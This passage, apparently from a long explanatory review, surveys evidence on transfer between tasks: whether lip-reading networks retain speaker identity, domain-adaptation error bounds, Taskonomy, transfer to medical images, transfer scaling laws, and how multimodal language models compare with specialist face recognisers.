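The pretrained network did better with 5 hours of labelled data than the network without pretraining did with 50. Shi, Mohamed and Hsu conclude that pretraining often matches or beats having ten times as much labelled data. But the result depends on how many people the labels cover. The 5 hours in the table came from 1,740 speakers. When the 5 hours came from only 15 speakers, the pretrained network's EER was 22.6%, worse than the 16.4% for a network trained from scratch on 50 hours from 156 speakers.

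The gain also can't be credited to lip reading alone, because the networks in the main comparison received audio too, and the last column shows that the voice provided most of the information. Adding the mouth video to the pretrained network reduced the EER by between 1.0 and 3.4 points. The recordings were clean, so the network hardly needed the lips to pick out the right voice, and the improvement probably reflects the mouth's appearance or movement.

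Most of the 2,800 hours came from VoxCeleb2, the same collection as the labelled clips, so some of the gain may have come from familiarity with that kind of recording and not from learning to predict speech. Pretraining on the same clips with a task unrelated to speech could separate the two effects, but this comparison did not include that test.

The mouth video became more useful after pretraining. With 5 hours of labels and no pretraining, adding it raised the equal error rate (EER) from 24.4% to 32.8%. With pretraining, adding it lowered the EER from 20.1% to 16.7%. Without pretraining, the network evidently could not learn enough about mouths from a few clips per person, while the pretrained one already had useful features.

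### Why a lip reader would keep identity

A lip-reading network should give the same output when different people say the same word, but it may need to take the speaker into account to do so. Suppose Ana opens her mouth 10 millimetres for the vowel in "bit" and 14 for the one in "bar", while Ben opens his 14 and 18. Without information about the speaker, an opening of 14 millimetres could be either vowel. If early layers estimate each person's usual opening, 12 millimetres for Ana and 16 for Ben, later layers can subtract it, which gives −2 for "bit" and +2 for "bar" with both speakers.

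Shi, Mohamed and Hsu suggest that AV-HuBERT's early layers extract information about the speaker to help later layers work out the speech sounds. They base this on earlier findings that such information improves speech recognition. If they are right, identity should be easier to find in the early layers than in the late ones.

The evidence on layers is indirect. Zhang, Wan and Pan used only the fourth block, so their result doesn't show whether identity fades later. Tseng and colleagues examined how heavily their classifiers weighted each block. Speech recognition relied mostly on the last two, while earlier blocks contributed more to speaker verification when the classifier had both video and sound. This fits the explanation, but a classifier may give a block little weight because another block contains the same information.

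The evidence that familiarity with a speaker helps is clearer. *Personalized Lip Reading* (2024) describes a lip reader that adapts to one person's lip appearance, speaking speed and use of language, and reports better sentence-level results from a small amount of that person's data. Shi and colleagues found that AV-HuBERT's word error rate was 18.0% on speakers from its training data and 30.5% on new ones.

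Some of that 12.5-point gap may have other causes. The familiar speakers' test clips probably came from the same talks as the training clips, so they would share a topic and vocabulary. Afouras and colleagues also say that the part of LRS3 that the clips came from overlaps in content with the larger training set, so the network may have trained on some of the same footage.

### Training a network to ignore the speaker

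Many designers of lip-reading networks regard information about the speaker as a problem, because a network can memorise how a few people look and then fail on everyone else. Wand and Schmidhuber (2017), in *Improving Speaker-Independent Lipreading with Domain-Adversarial Training*, tried to remove this information. Their network classified single words from GRID's 51-word vocabulary. When they trained it on one person, it got 81.9% of that person's test words right but only 13.5% of a new person's. With eight training speakers, the figures were 74.5% and 37.8%.

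They attached a second classifier to an early layer and trained it to identify the speaker. The classifier's own weights changed in the usual way, to reduce its errors. But for the layers it shared with the word classifier, Wand and Schmidhuber reversed the sign of its training signal, so those layers changed in a way that made speakers harder to identify. For each shared weight, the change is proportional to

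−(g_word − λ · g_speaker),

where g_word and g_speaker are the rates at which the two losses rise as the weight increases, and λ sets the strength of the reversed signal.

Suppose g_word is −0.2 and g_speaker is −0.3, so a larger weight would help the network recognise both words and speakers. Without the reversal, training on both tasks equally would change the weight in proportion to 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. With the reversal and λ = 1, the change is proportional to 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so training reduces the weight even though increasing it would help with words. With λ = 0.2, the change is proportional to 0.2 − 0.06 = 0.14, so the weight still increases. Wand and Schmidhuber started with λ at zero and gradually raised it to 1, and they warn strongly against starting above zero.

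The method also used untranscribed video of the new speaker. With one training speaker, accuracy on the new speaker rose from 13.5% to 19.2%, and 15 to 20 seconds of video were enough for nearly all of that gain. With eight training speakers, accuracy rose from 37.8% to 42.4%. On a separate group of speakers kept for the final evaluation, accuracy with eight training speakers rose less, from 46.5% to 49.3%.

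Even with these gains, most of the accuracy gap between familiar and new speakers remains. Wand and Schmidhuber measured word accuracy, not how well a new classifier could still identify speakers afterwards, so the method may have left much of the identity information in place. Identity may also have been only a small part of the problem.

Suppressing identity in an early layer improved lip reading, which seems to conflict with the idea that early layers need information about the speaker. The number of speakers may explain this. A network trained on one to eight people can't learn much about how mouths vary in general, so identity mainly helps it memorise. AV-HuBERT's training videos show thousands of people, so it has a much better chance of learning adjustments that also work for strangers. None of these studies tests this explanation directly.

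*Learning Separable Hidden Unit Contributions for Speaker-Adaptive Lip-Reading* (2023) describes a network that uses speaker features to strengthen speech information in its early layers and suppress everything else in its deeper ones. In *Landmark-Guided Cross-Speaker Lip Reading with Mutual Information Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced the mouth crop with small patches around 20 points on the lips, partly to remove personal appearance. They expected some information about identity to remain, so they first trained a speaker classifier alongside the lip reader. They then froze the classifier and trained the lip reader to reduce the mutual information between the classifier's features and the lip reader's later values. Mutual information measures how much can be learned about one set of values from another, and it is zero when the two are independent.

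Designers would have little reason to add these penalties if ordinary lip-reading training already removed identity.

### Which tests lip reading passes

A lip-reading network fails the zero-shot test by design, but it passes the frozen-features test, at least if it has AV-HuBERT's pretraining. The EER of 11.4% on silent video, after lip-reading training, is much better evidence for this than the 1.03% on LRS3. That is still poor for a face recogniser, but premise 1 of the argument from narrowness is about whether anything carries over, and a good deal of information about identity does.

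The evidence on fine-tuning is weaker. AV-HuBERT's pretraining clearly helps with identifying speakers, but the network had access to audio, and nobody in these studies fine-tuned a trained lip-reading model to recognise faces in silent video. Joint training is also untested here, because Wu and colleagues trained the two tasks together only as preparation for removing identity information.

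## When does training on one task help with another?

AV-HuBERT's pretraining on speech made it much easier to train a network to identify speakers. Other kinds of pretraining have helped less, and some have made performance worse. For zero-shot use, a mathematical result explains why a lip-reading model can't recognise faces even when it receives the same clips. For frozen features and fine-tuning, the best evidence comes from experiments, mostly on images.

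### An upper limit on error

Suppose an email company trains a spam filter on messages from its existing users and then switches it on for a new user who has labelled nothing. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, used this example to introduce the question of how badly such a filter can do. They proved that, for any rule the filter might learn,

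target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ.

- The source error is the fraction of the existing users' messages that the rule labels wrongly.
- d is the divergence, which measures how much the two sets of inputs differ. Take any two rules the filter could learn, and count how often they disagree on the old users' messages and how often on the new user's. Half of d is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair of rules. Measuring it requires no labels.
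- λ is the error of the best single rule for both groups, with its source and target errors added together. If the new user wants newsletters that everyone else calls spam, no single filter can satisfy them all, and λ is large.

If the source error is 2%, ½d is 10% and λ is 3%, the filter would mislabel at most 15% of the new user's messages. When engineers estimate d from samples, the limit also includes a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow.

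Ben-David and colleagues proved this for yes/no labels. Both domains must use the same two labels, but the right label for an input can differ between them, and λ accounts for that difference. The limit doesn't directly cover a lip reader that outputs sentences and a face recogniser that outputs names, but a yes/no version of the two tasks shows the difficulty. Suppose Ana and Ben's four clips are equally common.

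| Clip | Source task: is the word "blue"? | Target task: is the speaker Ana? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana "blue" | yes | yes |
| Ana "white" | no | yes |
| Ben "blue" | yes | no |
| Ben "white" | no | no |

A perfect lip reader has a source error of zero. The divergence is also zero, because both tasks use the same clips. But the right answers differ in the two middle rows, so any rule must get each of those clips wrong on one task or the other. Its error rates on the two tasks add up to at least 50%, which makes λ 50%. The upper limit on the target error is therefore 0 + 0 + 50% = 50%.

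The definition of λ also sets a lower limit on the target error. No rule's source and target errors can add up to less than λ, so the target error is at least λ minus the source error. The perfect lip reader has no source error left to reduce, and both limits on its target error are 50%, the same as guessing.

Moving a lip reader from TED talks to GRID's six-word commands is a different problem, because one rule could in principle transcribe both. This means λ could be small, and the obstacle is the difference between the inputs.

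These limits apply only to zero-shot use and don't rule out transfer through frozen features or fine-tuning. Ben-David and colleagues note that theories of multi-task learning, which require labels for every task, can give useful results even when the best rules for the tasks are quite different.

They also considered training on source and target data together, with a weight of w on target errors and 1 − w on source errors. This weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − w)(½d + λ). In the example, a weight of 0.9 on the speaker labels limits the difference to 5 points. With plenty of target labels, w can be close to 1 and the source data hardly matter, but with few, it may be worth giving the source data more weight even though some of the examples are misleading. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended this kind of limit to other measures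 of error.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

People sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, as evidence that a general learner is impossible. For learning from labelled examples, the main result is that if every possible way of labelling the inputs is equally likely, all learning algorithms have the same average accuracy on inputs they haven't seen.

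Suppose an algorithm sees the correct yes/no labels for three of four clips and has to label the last one. If all labellings are equally likely, the last label is "yes" half the time, whatever the other three were, so no algorithm can do better than guessing at random.

A learner therefore needs assumptions about the tasks it will face, and earlier training that helps on some conceivable tasks must hurt on others.

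However, those other tasks may not matter. There are 2^1000 ways to give yes/no labels to 1,000 photographs, and almost all of them follow no pattern, so nobody wants a network that can learn them. The tasks people care about share regularities, such as objects having edges and lips moving smoothly, and a learner that exploits these could do well on a very wide range of those tasks. The theorems don't determine how wide that range is, so researchers have to measure it.

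### Similar and dissimilar tasks

The random halves of ImageNet in the experiment were quite alike. ImageNet has 13 kinds of cat, for example, so each half would get about six or seven. Yosinski and colleagues also tried a split that made the halves as different as possible, with 551 classes of man-made things in one and 449 natural classes in the other.

Copying and freezing as many layers as possible caused negative transfer, reducing accuracy by 8% with the random halves and 25% with the man-made and natural halves.

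Even so, features from the distant half worked far better than random ones. When Yosinski and colleagues froze three or more layers at random values, accuracy fell almost to chance, although they warn that other training settings might have done better. The first layer seems to be the most general. In nearly every network trained on photographs, with or without labels, it learns to detect stripes at various angles and blobs of colour.

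Fine-tuning the copied layers helped with the random halves, even though the target half had about 645,000 labelled images. Longer training can't explain this, because control networks that started with layers already trained on the target half received just as much training and didn't improve in the same way. Yosinski and colleagues report no fine-tuning results for the man-made and natural halves, so the gain may not hold when the tasks differ more.

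The networks studied in 2014 had only eight layers. Current image networks are much deeper and often learn without labels, so the layer numbers from that study don't apply to them.

### Which vision tasks help which

Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018), in *Taskonomy*, compared 26 tasks on the same photographs, so differences between inputs could not affect the results. Their collection has 4 million images from inside about 600 buildings, each with labels for every task. The tasks include finding edges, estimating how far away each point is, working out which way each surface faces and naming the type of room. The method has four steps:

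1. Train a separate network for each task on 120,000 images. All the networks have the same design up to the output part.
2. Freeze each network and train a small two-layer network on its internal values to do one of the other tasks, with at most 16,000 images.
3. For each target task, count how often one source gives a better result than another on the same test image. This avoids comparing losses that have different units.
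4. Use an optimisation program to choose which tasks to train in full and which to derive from them, given a limit on the number of fully trained tasks.

Zamir and colleagues trained about 3,000 of the small networks, which took nearly 48,000 hours on graphics processors. The tasks fell into four groups according to what they were useful for: three-dimensional tasks, two-dimensional tasks, tasks about the meaning of a scene, and tasks with a short geometric answer, such as the camera's position.

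Transfer between two tasks was often stronger one way than the other. Training a network to estimate the direction a surface faces helped more with estimating distance than the reverse, even though surface direction can be calculated from the distances to the surface's points.

Choosing good source tasks reduced the labels needed for a set of ten tasks by about two thirds, with nearly the same performance. Training ten networks on 120,000 images each takes 1.2 million labels. Training two in full and deriving the other eight from them with 16,000 images each takes 368,000, which is 69% fewer. Randomly chosen sources did much worse than the optimised ones, so the saving depends on knowing which tasks are related.

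The photographs all show indoor scenes, and Zamir and colleagues calculated many of the labels from the same three-dimensional models of the buildings, so the close relationships among the geometric tasks are unsurprising. They checked two of their rankings by fine-tuning the networks on other collections. The predicted order of the sources correlated with the results at 0.82 on ImageNet and 0.86 on Places, a collection of scene photographs. That is good evidence that the relationships aren't peculiar to these buildings, though it covers only object and scene recognition.

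Training on one task first may help a model learn a second, even when training on both together works poorly. The survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that how well tasks transfer doesn't always match how well they train together, so Taskonomy's transfer-based groups can't be used directly to decide which tasks should share a network.

### From photographs to medical images

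Medical images are a harder test because they look very different from the photographs in ImageNet. Those photographs usually have one clear subject, while a doctor examining an image of a retina may be looking for tiny red dots.

In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, with and without pretraining on ImageNet. They measured the AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen diseased eye higher than a randomly chosen eye without the disease. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows the results for ResNet-50, a standard image network with about 24 million weights.

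| Retina images for training | AUC from scratch | AUC with pretraining | Transfer gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92.2% | 94.6% | 2.4 points |
| 10,000 | 93.3% | 94.8% | 1.5 points |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.7% | 0.4 points |
| 100,000 | 95.9% | 96.0% | 0.1 points |
| about 250,000 | 96.4% | 96.7% | 0.3 points |

Even the gain at 5,000 images is partly due to the choice of network. ResNet-50 is very large for so few examples. A simpler network about a third of its size reached 93.6% without pretraining, so pretraining improved on the best alternative by only 1.0 point. Pretraining the smaller network added 0.3 points.

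Some of the gain also came from the scale of the pretrained weights rather than from learned features. Raghu and colleagues set each layer's weights to random values with the same average and spread as the pretrained weights, which preserves their scale but destroys everything the network has learned about images. With 10,000 retina images, this raised the AUC from 93.3% to 94.4%, nearly three quarters of the gain from full pretraining. The network reused features mostly in its lowest layers. Artificial stripe detectors in the first layer worked as well as pretrained ones, which fits Yosinski and colleagues' finding that this layer is general.

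Raghu and colleagues also trained five networks on about 223,000 chest X-rays. The averages below come from their results for each network.

| Finding on the X-ray | Networks that improved with pretraining | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 5 of 5 | +2.8 points |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 4 of 5 | +1.2 points |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 4 of 5 | +0.8 points |
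| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 2 of 5 | −0.1 points |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) | 1 of 5 | −1.1 points |

Many of the individual differences are no larger than the variation between training runs. The clearest case of negative transfer is on consolidation, where pretraining lowered the AUC of one of the small networks from 88.1% to 86.2%, well beyond that variation. Raghu and colleagues list cardiomegaly among the findings on which pretraining did slightly worse, but in their figures it helped four of the five networks. Their overall conclusion that transfer offers little benefit fits the retina results better than those for edema. They also did not tune the training settings for each network, and doing so might have changed some of these small differences.

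Researchers now have much stronger pretrained networks, such as Meta's DINOv3, which learned from natural images without labels. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) describes promising results on specific medical tasks but adds that they often depend on careful tuning. According to the paper, it is still unclear whether more pretraining on natural images improves medical performance and whether any improvement holds across different kinds of scan. *Beyond Natural-Image Foundation Models* (2026) tests whether pretraining on satellite images helps with tasks on images of the eye, such as tracing blood vessels. Researchers evidently still have to test a source of pretraining images to find out whether it helps. The newer work gives reason to doubt that the small gains Raghu and colleagues found apply to every pretrained network, but it doesn't overturn their finding that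 the gain depends on the task and the amount of data.

### Do better ImageNet models transfer better?

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested whether progress on the source task carries over. They fine-tuned 19 networks pretrained on ImageNet, whose accuracy there ranged from 57% to 83%, on each of six image collections made for practical purposes. The last column shows how many points the score on each collection rose, on average, for every 10-point rise in ImageNet accuracy. It covers only networks with at least 70% accuracy on ImageNet.

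| Collection | Task | Gain per 10 ImageNet points |
|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | locate proteins in microscope images | 2.9 |
| Caltech Camera Traps | identify wild animals | 1.1 |
| SIIM-ISIC | detect skin cancer | 0.5 |
| Cassava | identify leaf diseases | 0.2 |
| APTOS | grade diabetic eye disease | 0.1 |
| EuroSAT | classify land use from satellite images | 0.0 |

Kornblith and colleagues had earlier found a strong link between a model's ImageNet accuracy and how well it transfers to 12 other datasets. Fang and colleagues point out that all 12 came from the web, as ImageNet did. They repeated one of those tests with their own methods and again found a strong link, so the two studies' results probably differ because of the datasets.

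Most networks already got more than 99% right on EuroSAT, which left little room for improvement. That doesn't explain the eye-disease result, because scores there could still rise. The winning entry in a public competition scored 0.936, where 1 means perfect agreement with the clinicians, while Fang and colleagues' best entries scored 0.896 with extra training images and other improvements. Work on the particular task helped more than a better ImageNet network. Varying the colours and geometry of the training images raised the score by about 0.03, while switching to a deeper network of the same type slightly lowered it.

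Leaving out the weaker networks makes the relationship look less strong, because correlations usually fall when the range of scores narrows. Fang and colleagues describe what seem to be strong upward trends over the full range of scores. Early progress on ImageNet apparently carried over to these tasks, but later progress carried over much less.

*BioBench* (2025) supports this with 46 newer networks and three ecology tasks, including recognising animal behaviour in drone video. Among networks with ImageNet accuracy above 75%, the rank correlation between that accuracy and performance on the ecology tasks was below 0.25. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which of these already good networks is best for ecology, but pretraining could still help all of them.

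Changing the pretraining data can work better than improving the network. Fang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on varied captioned images from the web. The version that takes larger images beat all the ImageNet networks. Among networks of the same design, CLIP's broader data helped on three of the six collections, but its effect on the other three was less clear.

### Measuring transfer in units of data

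Gains in accuracy are hard to compare between tasks. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) instead measured how much data from the target task the earlier training replaces. They trained language models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some models started from scratch, some had first trained on English text, and others on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages.

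For each pretrained model, they worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. They call this the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that

D_T = k · (D_F)^α · N^β,

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of weights in the model, apart from those that encode vocabulary and position. The other values are constants that they fitted to the results.

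| Pretraining | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half other code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

Take a model with 40 million weights, pretrained on text and fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python. Then 300,000^0.18 is about 9.68 and 40,000,000^0.38 is about 774, so

D_T ≈ 19,000 × 9.68 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters.

Pretraining on English was worth about 475 times as much Python as the model received, according to the formula. Hernandez and colleagues' graph shows roughly 1,000 times for the same case, so the formula is accurate only to within a factor of about two here. For the mixed pretraining, the formula gives about 546 million characters of Python, or 1,800 times what the model received.

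The benefit falls quickly as target data increase. The figure of 475 drops to about 72 with ten times as much Python, but rises to about 1,140 if the model is ten times larger and the Python stays at the original 300,000 characters.

The text collection might have contained some Python, which would make the transfer look larger than it was. To check, Hernandez and colleagues added Python equal to 0.3% of the text, roughly the amount that would have explained the models' performance before fine-tuning. If hidden Python had been responsible, this addition should have doubled the effective data. The effective data instead grew by a factor of 4.5, so they concluded that most of the benefit came from the text.

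The formula holds only when target data are scarce. When there were more than 100 million characters of Python, the smallest models, which had about a million weights, did better trained from scratch than pretrained. Pretrained models of this size did not catch up even with far more Python than they needed to get close to their best performance. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification", meaning that pretraining leaves the weights unable to adapt well. They did not test whether better training settings would prevent it, and they say large models might behave differently.

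They also studied only one target, Python, so other pairs of domains may not follow the same formula. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fitted a different one to a model with 2.8 billion weights:

loss = (A · p^(−a) + G) · f^(−b) + E.

Here p is the amount of pretraining data, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the loss that no amount of training can remove. A, a and b are fitted constants, and G is the "transfer gap". With unlimited pretraining data, the term containing p disappears but G remains, so unless G is zero, the model still needs fine-tuning data to approach E.

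For images, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) found that the amount of pretraining data had the largest effect on the target task, followed by model size, and that the amount of fine-tuning data had a comparatively modest effect. Hernandez and colleagues similarly estimated that making the model ten times larger helped about as much as using 100 times more fine-tuning data. The newer work therefore supports using large pretrained models, but the transfer gap is a reason to doubt that pretraining alone will be enough.

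### What makes transfer likely

The evidence is strongest that earlier training helps when data for the target task is scarce. The gain it gave ResNet-50 on retina images shrank from 2.4 points to almost nothing as the number of images grew, and AV-HuBERT's gain on speaker identification shrank in a similar way. With enough target data, earlier training can even reduce performance, as it did for the smallest Python models.

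Larger models also tend to gain more from pretraining, partly because they do badly when trained from scratch on little data. On 5,000 retina images, most of the large network's gain made up for this weakness, which the smaller network did not have. The pretrained large network still scored higher, at 94.6% compared with 93.9% for the best small one.

How much training on one task helps with another depends only partly on whether they share the same kind of input. Every task in Taskonomy used the same photographs, yet training on some tasks helped far more than training on others. Fang and colleagues found that networks that performed better on ImageNet helped most with microscope images, which look nothing like ImageNet, and hardly at all with ordinary photographs of leaves.

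Shared structure probably matters more. Two tasks share structure when they need the same intermediate information, as estimating distance and estimating surface direction do. But researchers usually infer shared structure from successful transfer, so it explains results better than it predicts them. Taskonomy's rankings are a partial exception, since they predicted results on two other image collections fairly well.

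A lip reader and a face recogniser both need to represent the shape of the mouth, but most of what distinguishes one face from another is irrelevant to reading lips. Labelled photographs of faces are also plentiful. Lip-reading training would therefore probably help a face recogniser trained on only a few labelled faces, but add little to one trained on millions.

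## Can one model do both jobs, and as well as the specialists?

Some chatbots accept pictures and video as well as text, so a user could ask the same model for a transcript of a silent clip or for the identity of the speaker. Such a model can at least produce a suitable kind of output for both jobs. Researchers have tested these models much more thoroughly on face recognition than on lip-reading.

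### Asking a general model to compare faces

A multimodal language model joins a language model to an encoder, a network that turns images into lists of numbers that the language model can process alongside words. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, tested 27 openly available models of this kind. They showed each model pairs of photographs and asked it to answer "yes" or "no" to whether both showed the same person. In each of the six test sets, half the pairs showed the same person, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They left out commercial models because the licences of the photograph collections did not allow their use.

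The table compares the most accurate of these models, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B, with two specialist networks of the same design, one trained on real photographs and the other on synthetic faces.

| Photographs compared | Qwen2-VL-7B | Specialist, synthetic faces | Specialist, real faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web photographs | 93.3% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| Both from the front | 93.1% | 98.9% | 99.99% |
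| One from the front, one in profile | 86.9% | 92.2% | 98.3% |
| Different poses | 75.3% | 85.6% | 92.1% |
| Different ages | 72.0% | 91.5% | 95.5% |
| 30 years apart | 66.0% | 90.4% | 98.3% |
| Average | 81.1% | 92.8% | 97.3% |

On average, Qwen2-VL-7B made about seven times as many errors as the better specialist. It did worst when the photographs were taken decades apart. Specialist training penalises a network for separating two photographs of the same person, however much the person has aged. General models learn largely from images paired with text, and a caption such as "an elderly man in a suit" does little to teach a model to connect the man with a picture of him at 30.

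Many of the other models could hardly do the task, and ten of the 27 scored within two points of chance. Larger models did not reliably do better. The 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-VL averaged 70.3%, while the 7-billion-weight version averaged 76.6%.

A yes/no question might understate a model's ability, because a model that answers "yes" too readily will score badly even if it can tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, avoided this problem by asking for a similarity score from 0 to 100 and trying every threshold. On RFW, a set of faces from four ethnic groups, Qwen2-VL-7B had an equal error rate (EER) of 34.4%, which means it judged about 66% of pairs correctly. In the earlier yes/no test on RFW, it averaged 67.8%, and the better specialist averaged 98.4%. The two studies prepared the photographs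 differently, but the model still did far worse than the specialist when asked for a score.

The models did better on IJB-C, where each set to be compared contains about 20 pictures or video frames on average. Öztürk and colleagues had each model score every pair of pictures across the two sets, then averaged the scores. Qwen2-VL-7B's EER fell to 8.5%, and FaceLLM-8B, a general model fine-tuned for face analysis, reached 5.1%. However, with the threshold set to allow one false match per 1,000 different-person comparisons, no model accepted more than about 26% of the true matches.

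This method is also slow. Comparing two sets of 20 pictures takes 400 prompts, whereas a specialist calculates 40 embeddings and can reuse them in later comparisons. Testing each model on 10,000 comparisons took Öztürk and colleagues an average of about 20 days on an Nvidia H100 processor.

### What the image encoder already contains

LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the models that did no better than chance, scored exactly 50% on all six yes/no tests, but its encoder holds a good deal of information about identity. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) compared the encoder's embeddings directly, without the language model. With the threshold set to allow one false match in 10,000, the encoder recognised 63.5% of same-person pairs in Labeled Faces in the Wild. That would be about 82% accuracy on a test with equal numbers of same-person and different-person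 pairs.

The two studies used different pairs from that collection, but this can't explain a 32-point difference. LLaVA evidently fails the zero-shot test partly because its language model uses the encoder's output poorly. Unlike a lip-reading model, LLaVA can output the right answer, but it hasn't learned to.

Even so, general encoders did much worse than specialists on normal face crops. The next table shows the percentage of same-person pairs that each network recognised at the same threshold. BLIP2 and OpenCLIP are general models, and AdaFace is a specialist similar to ArcFace.

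| Image size | BLIP2 | OpenCLIP | ArcFace | AdaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels (face only) | 78.9% | 65.0% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| 160 pixels (some surroundings) | 82.0% | 76.8% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| 250 pixels (whole picture) | 41.9% | 81.7% | 32.9% | 77.3% |

Sony and colleagues conclude that the specialists won on every dataset, but in their own figures OpenCLIP did better than either specialist on the whole picture. It could use hair, ears and shoulders, and perhaps clothing or background if two photographs came from the same event. This result matters little in practice, because engineers can crop the picture before giving it to a specialist. But it shows how narrow ArcFace is, since a looser crop of the same photographs reduced its score from 99% to 33%.

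Labeled Faces in the Wild is also an easy test. On a much larger collection of web photographs, BLIP2 recognised 50.2% of same-person pairs at this threshold, compared with 99.3% for AdaFace.

### Combining the two kinds of model

A general model could still be useful if it makes different mistakes from a specialist. Sony and colleagues combined the similarity scores of BLIP2 and AdaFace and tested them on IJB-B, another face dataset. With one false match allowed per million, the share of same-person pairs that the system recognised rose from 72.6% to 83.3%.

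Most of that gain was available without a general model. ArcFace alone reached 81.3%, and adding BLIP2 raised this to only 82.6%. IJB-B has 8 million different-person pairs, so at one false match per million, about eight pairs determine the threshold, and a few unusual photographs could change the result considerably. When Sony and colleagues allowed one false match per 10,000, adding BLIP2 to AdaFace raised the score from 94.4% to 96.1%. Their main results don't include a combination of two specialists, so we can't tell from them whether it matters that the second model is a general one.

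Sony and colleagues also tested two commercial chatbots, OpenAI's GPT-4o and xAI's Grok-4, on 4,000 pairs chosen because they were especially hard for AdaFace. Half the pairs showed the same person and half showed different people. GPT-4o got 74.5% right, Grok-4 58.6% and AdaFace 42.0%. The selection guaranteed that AdaFace would do badly, and it got all 2,000 different-person pairs wrong, so these scores don't show that the chatbots are better. In a broader test with 4,489 same-person pairs and 20,000 randomly chosen different-person pairs, adding either chatbot's score to AdaFace's did not improve the results.

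GPT-4o's answers were also easily swayed by the prompt. On 200 pairs of photos from Labeled Faces in the Wild, it got every pair right when asked only whether both photos showed the same person. When it was also given AdaFace's answer and asked for an explanation, it got only 116 right. It gave the same answer as AdaFace on most of the pairs that AdaFace had got wrong.

These tests are limited, and the models they cover are no longer the strongest available. No published study seems to compare the leading commercial models of 2026 with a specialist model on the standard face tests.

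### Refusing and being unable

Companies often train chatbots not to identify people. OpenAI (2023) says in its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* that it trained the model to refuse such requests because of the risk to privacy. A refusal to name someone is therefore weak evidence that the model can't do it.

Models are less likely to refuse when asked to compare two photographs, but GPT-4o still declined to score 221 of Sony and colleagues' 4,000 hard pairs. They counted these refusals as errors in reporting its accuracy as 74.5%, and excluding them raises it to 78.8%. The openly available models answered the same kind of question and still did much worse than the specialists, so refusals can't explain that gap.

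### Giving a language model the ability to lip-read

Developers usually add lip reading to a language model by attaching an encoder that has already learned from videos of speech. Cappellazzo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-AVSR*, describe a system that transcribes sound, silent video or both. It processes silent video in four steps:

1. AV-HuBERT turns the frames of the mouth crop into lists of numbers.
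2. The system averages neighbouring lists in groups of two or five, which shortens the sequence.
3. Two small layers convert each list into the form that the language model uses for pieces of text.
4. The language model receives these lists with the instruction "Transcribe video to text" and predicts the transcript one piece at a time.

Cappellazzo and colleagues kept the language model's billion or so original weights frozen and trained small additions to them. If Z is the input to a layer and W its frozen table of weights, the layer's new output is

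ZW + α(ZA)B,

where A and B are two narrow tables of trainable weights and α sets the size of their effect. If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million weights. With a width of 64, A and B together contain about 262,000, or 6% as many.

On silent video from LRS3, the three versions of Omni-AVSR had a word error rate (WER) of 26.6% to 26.8%, compared with 27.4% for a similar system trained only for lip reading. With sound alone, the WER was 1.1% or 1.2%, about the same as for a system trained separately for that task. One set of weights can therefore handle several speech tasks without a noticeable loss. But these tasks all have the same correct output, the transcript, so they don't conflict the way lip reading and face recognition do.

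Omni-AVSR's word error rate is about twice FLARE's, so it is also far from the best lip reader. Both systems are specialists with a generalist part, a language model that they use as a decoder.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models in Visual Speech Recognition*, measured how much the generalist part, the language model, contributes. They used one visual encoder with several decoders to lip-read a single Chinese speaker. With an ordinary six-layer decoder, the system got 49.3% of characters wrong. The error rate was 45.2% with a language model of 7 billion weights and 41.9% with one of 32 billion. Supplying the text of the previous 30 seconds and letting the model revise its transcript reduced the error rate to 38.2%.

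The preceding text came from the soundtrack, which silent video would not have, so 41.9% is the fairer figure. Knowledge of language clearly helps, but even a large language model could not make up for most of the information the encoder failed to extract from the lips.

### No test of lip reading without special training

There seems to be no published zero-shot test of a general model on silent speech. Even broad test collections leave it out. *XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 61,320 questions about text, images, video and sound, divided into 17 kinds of task, none of which requires lip reading. Some questions use muted video, for example to ask about the order of events. The questions about emotions in conversations also use muted clips, but they supply a transcript.

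General models may also receive too few frames to lip-read. Lip-reading models usually process 25 frames a second. Qwen (2026), the Alibaba team behind Qwen2-VL, says its newer model Qwen3.5-Omni can process 400 seconds of video at one frame a second. People reading aloud typically produce about four syllables a second, so at one frame a second the model would miss most of the mouth shapes. Qwen3.5-Omni can vary its frame rate, so a short clip might receive more frames. A fair test of its lip-reading would have to give it enough frames.

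### Do the two skills share machinery?

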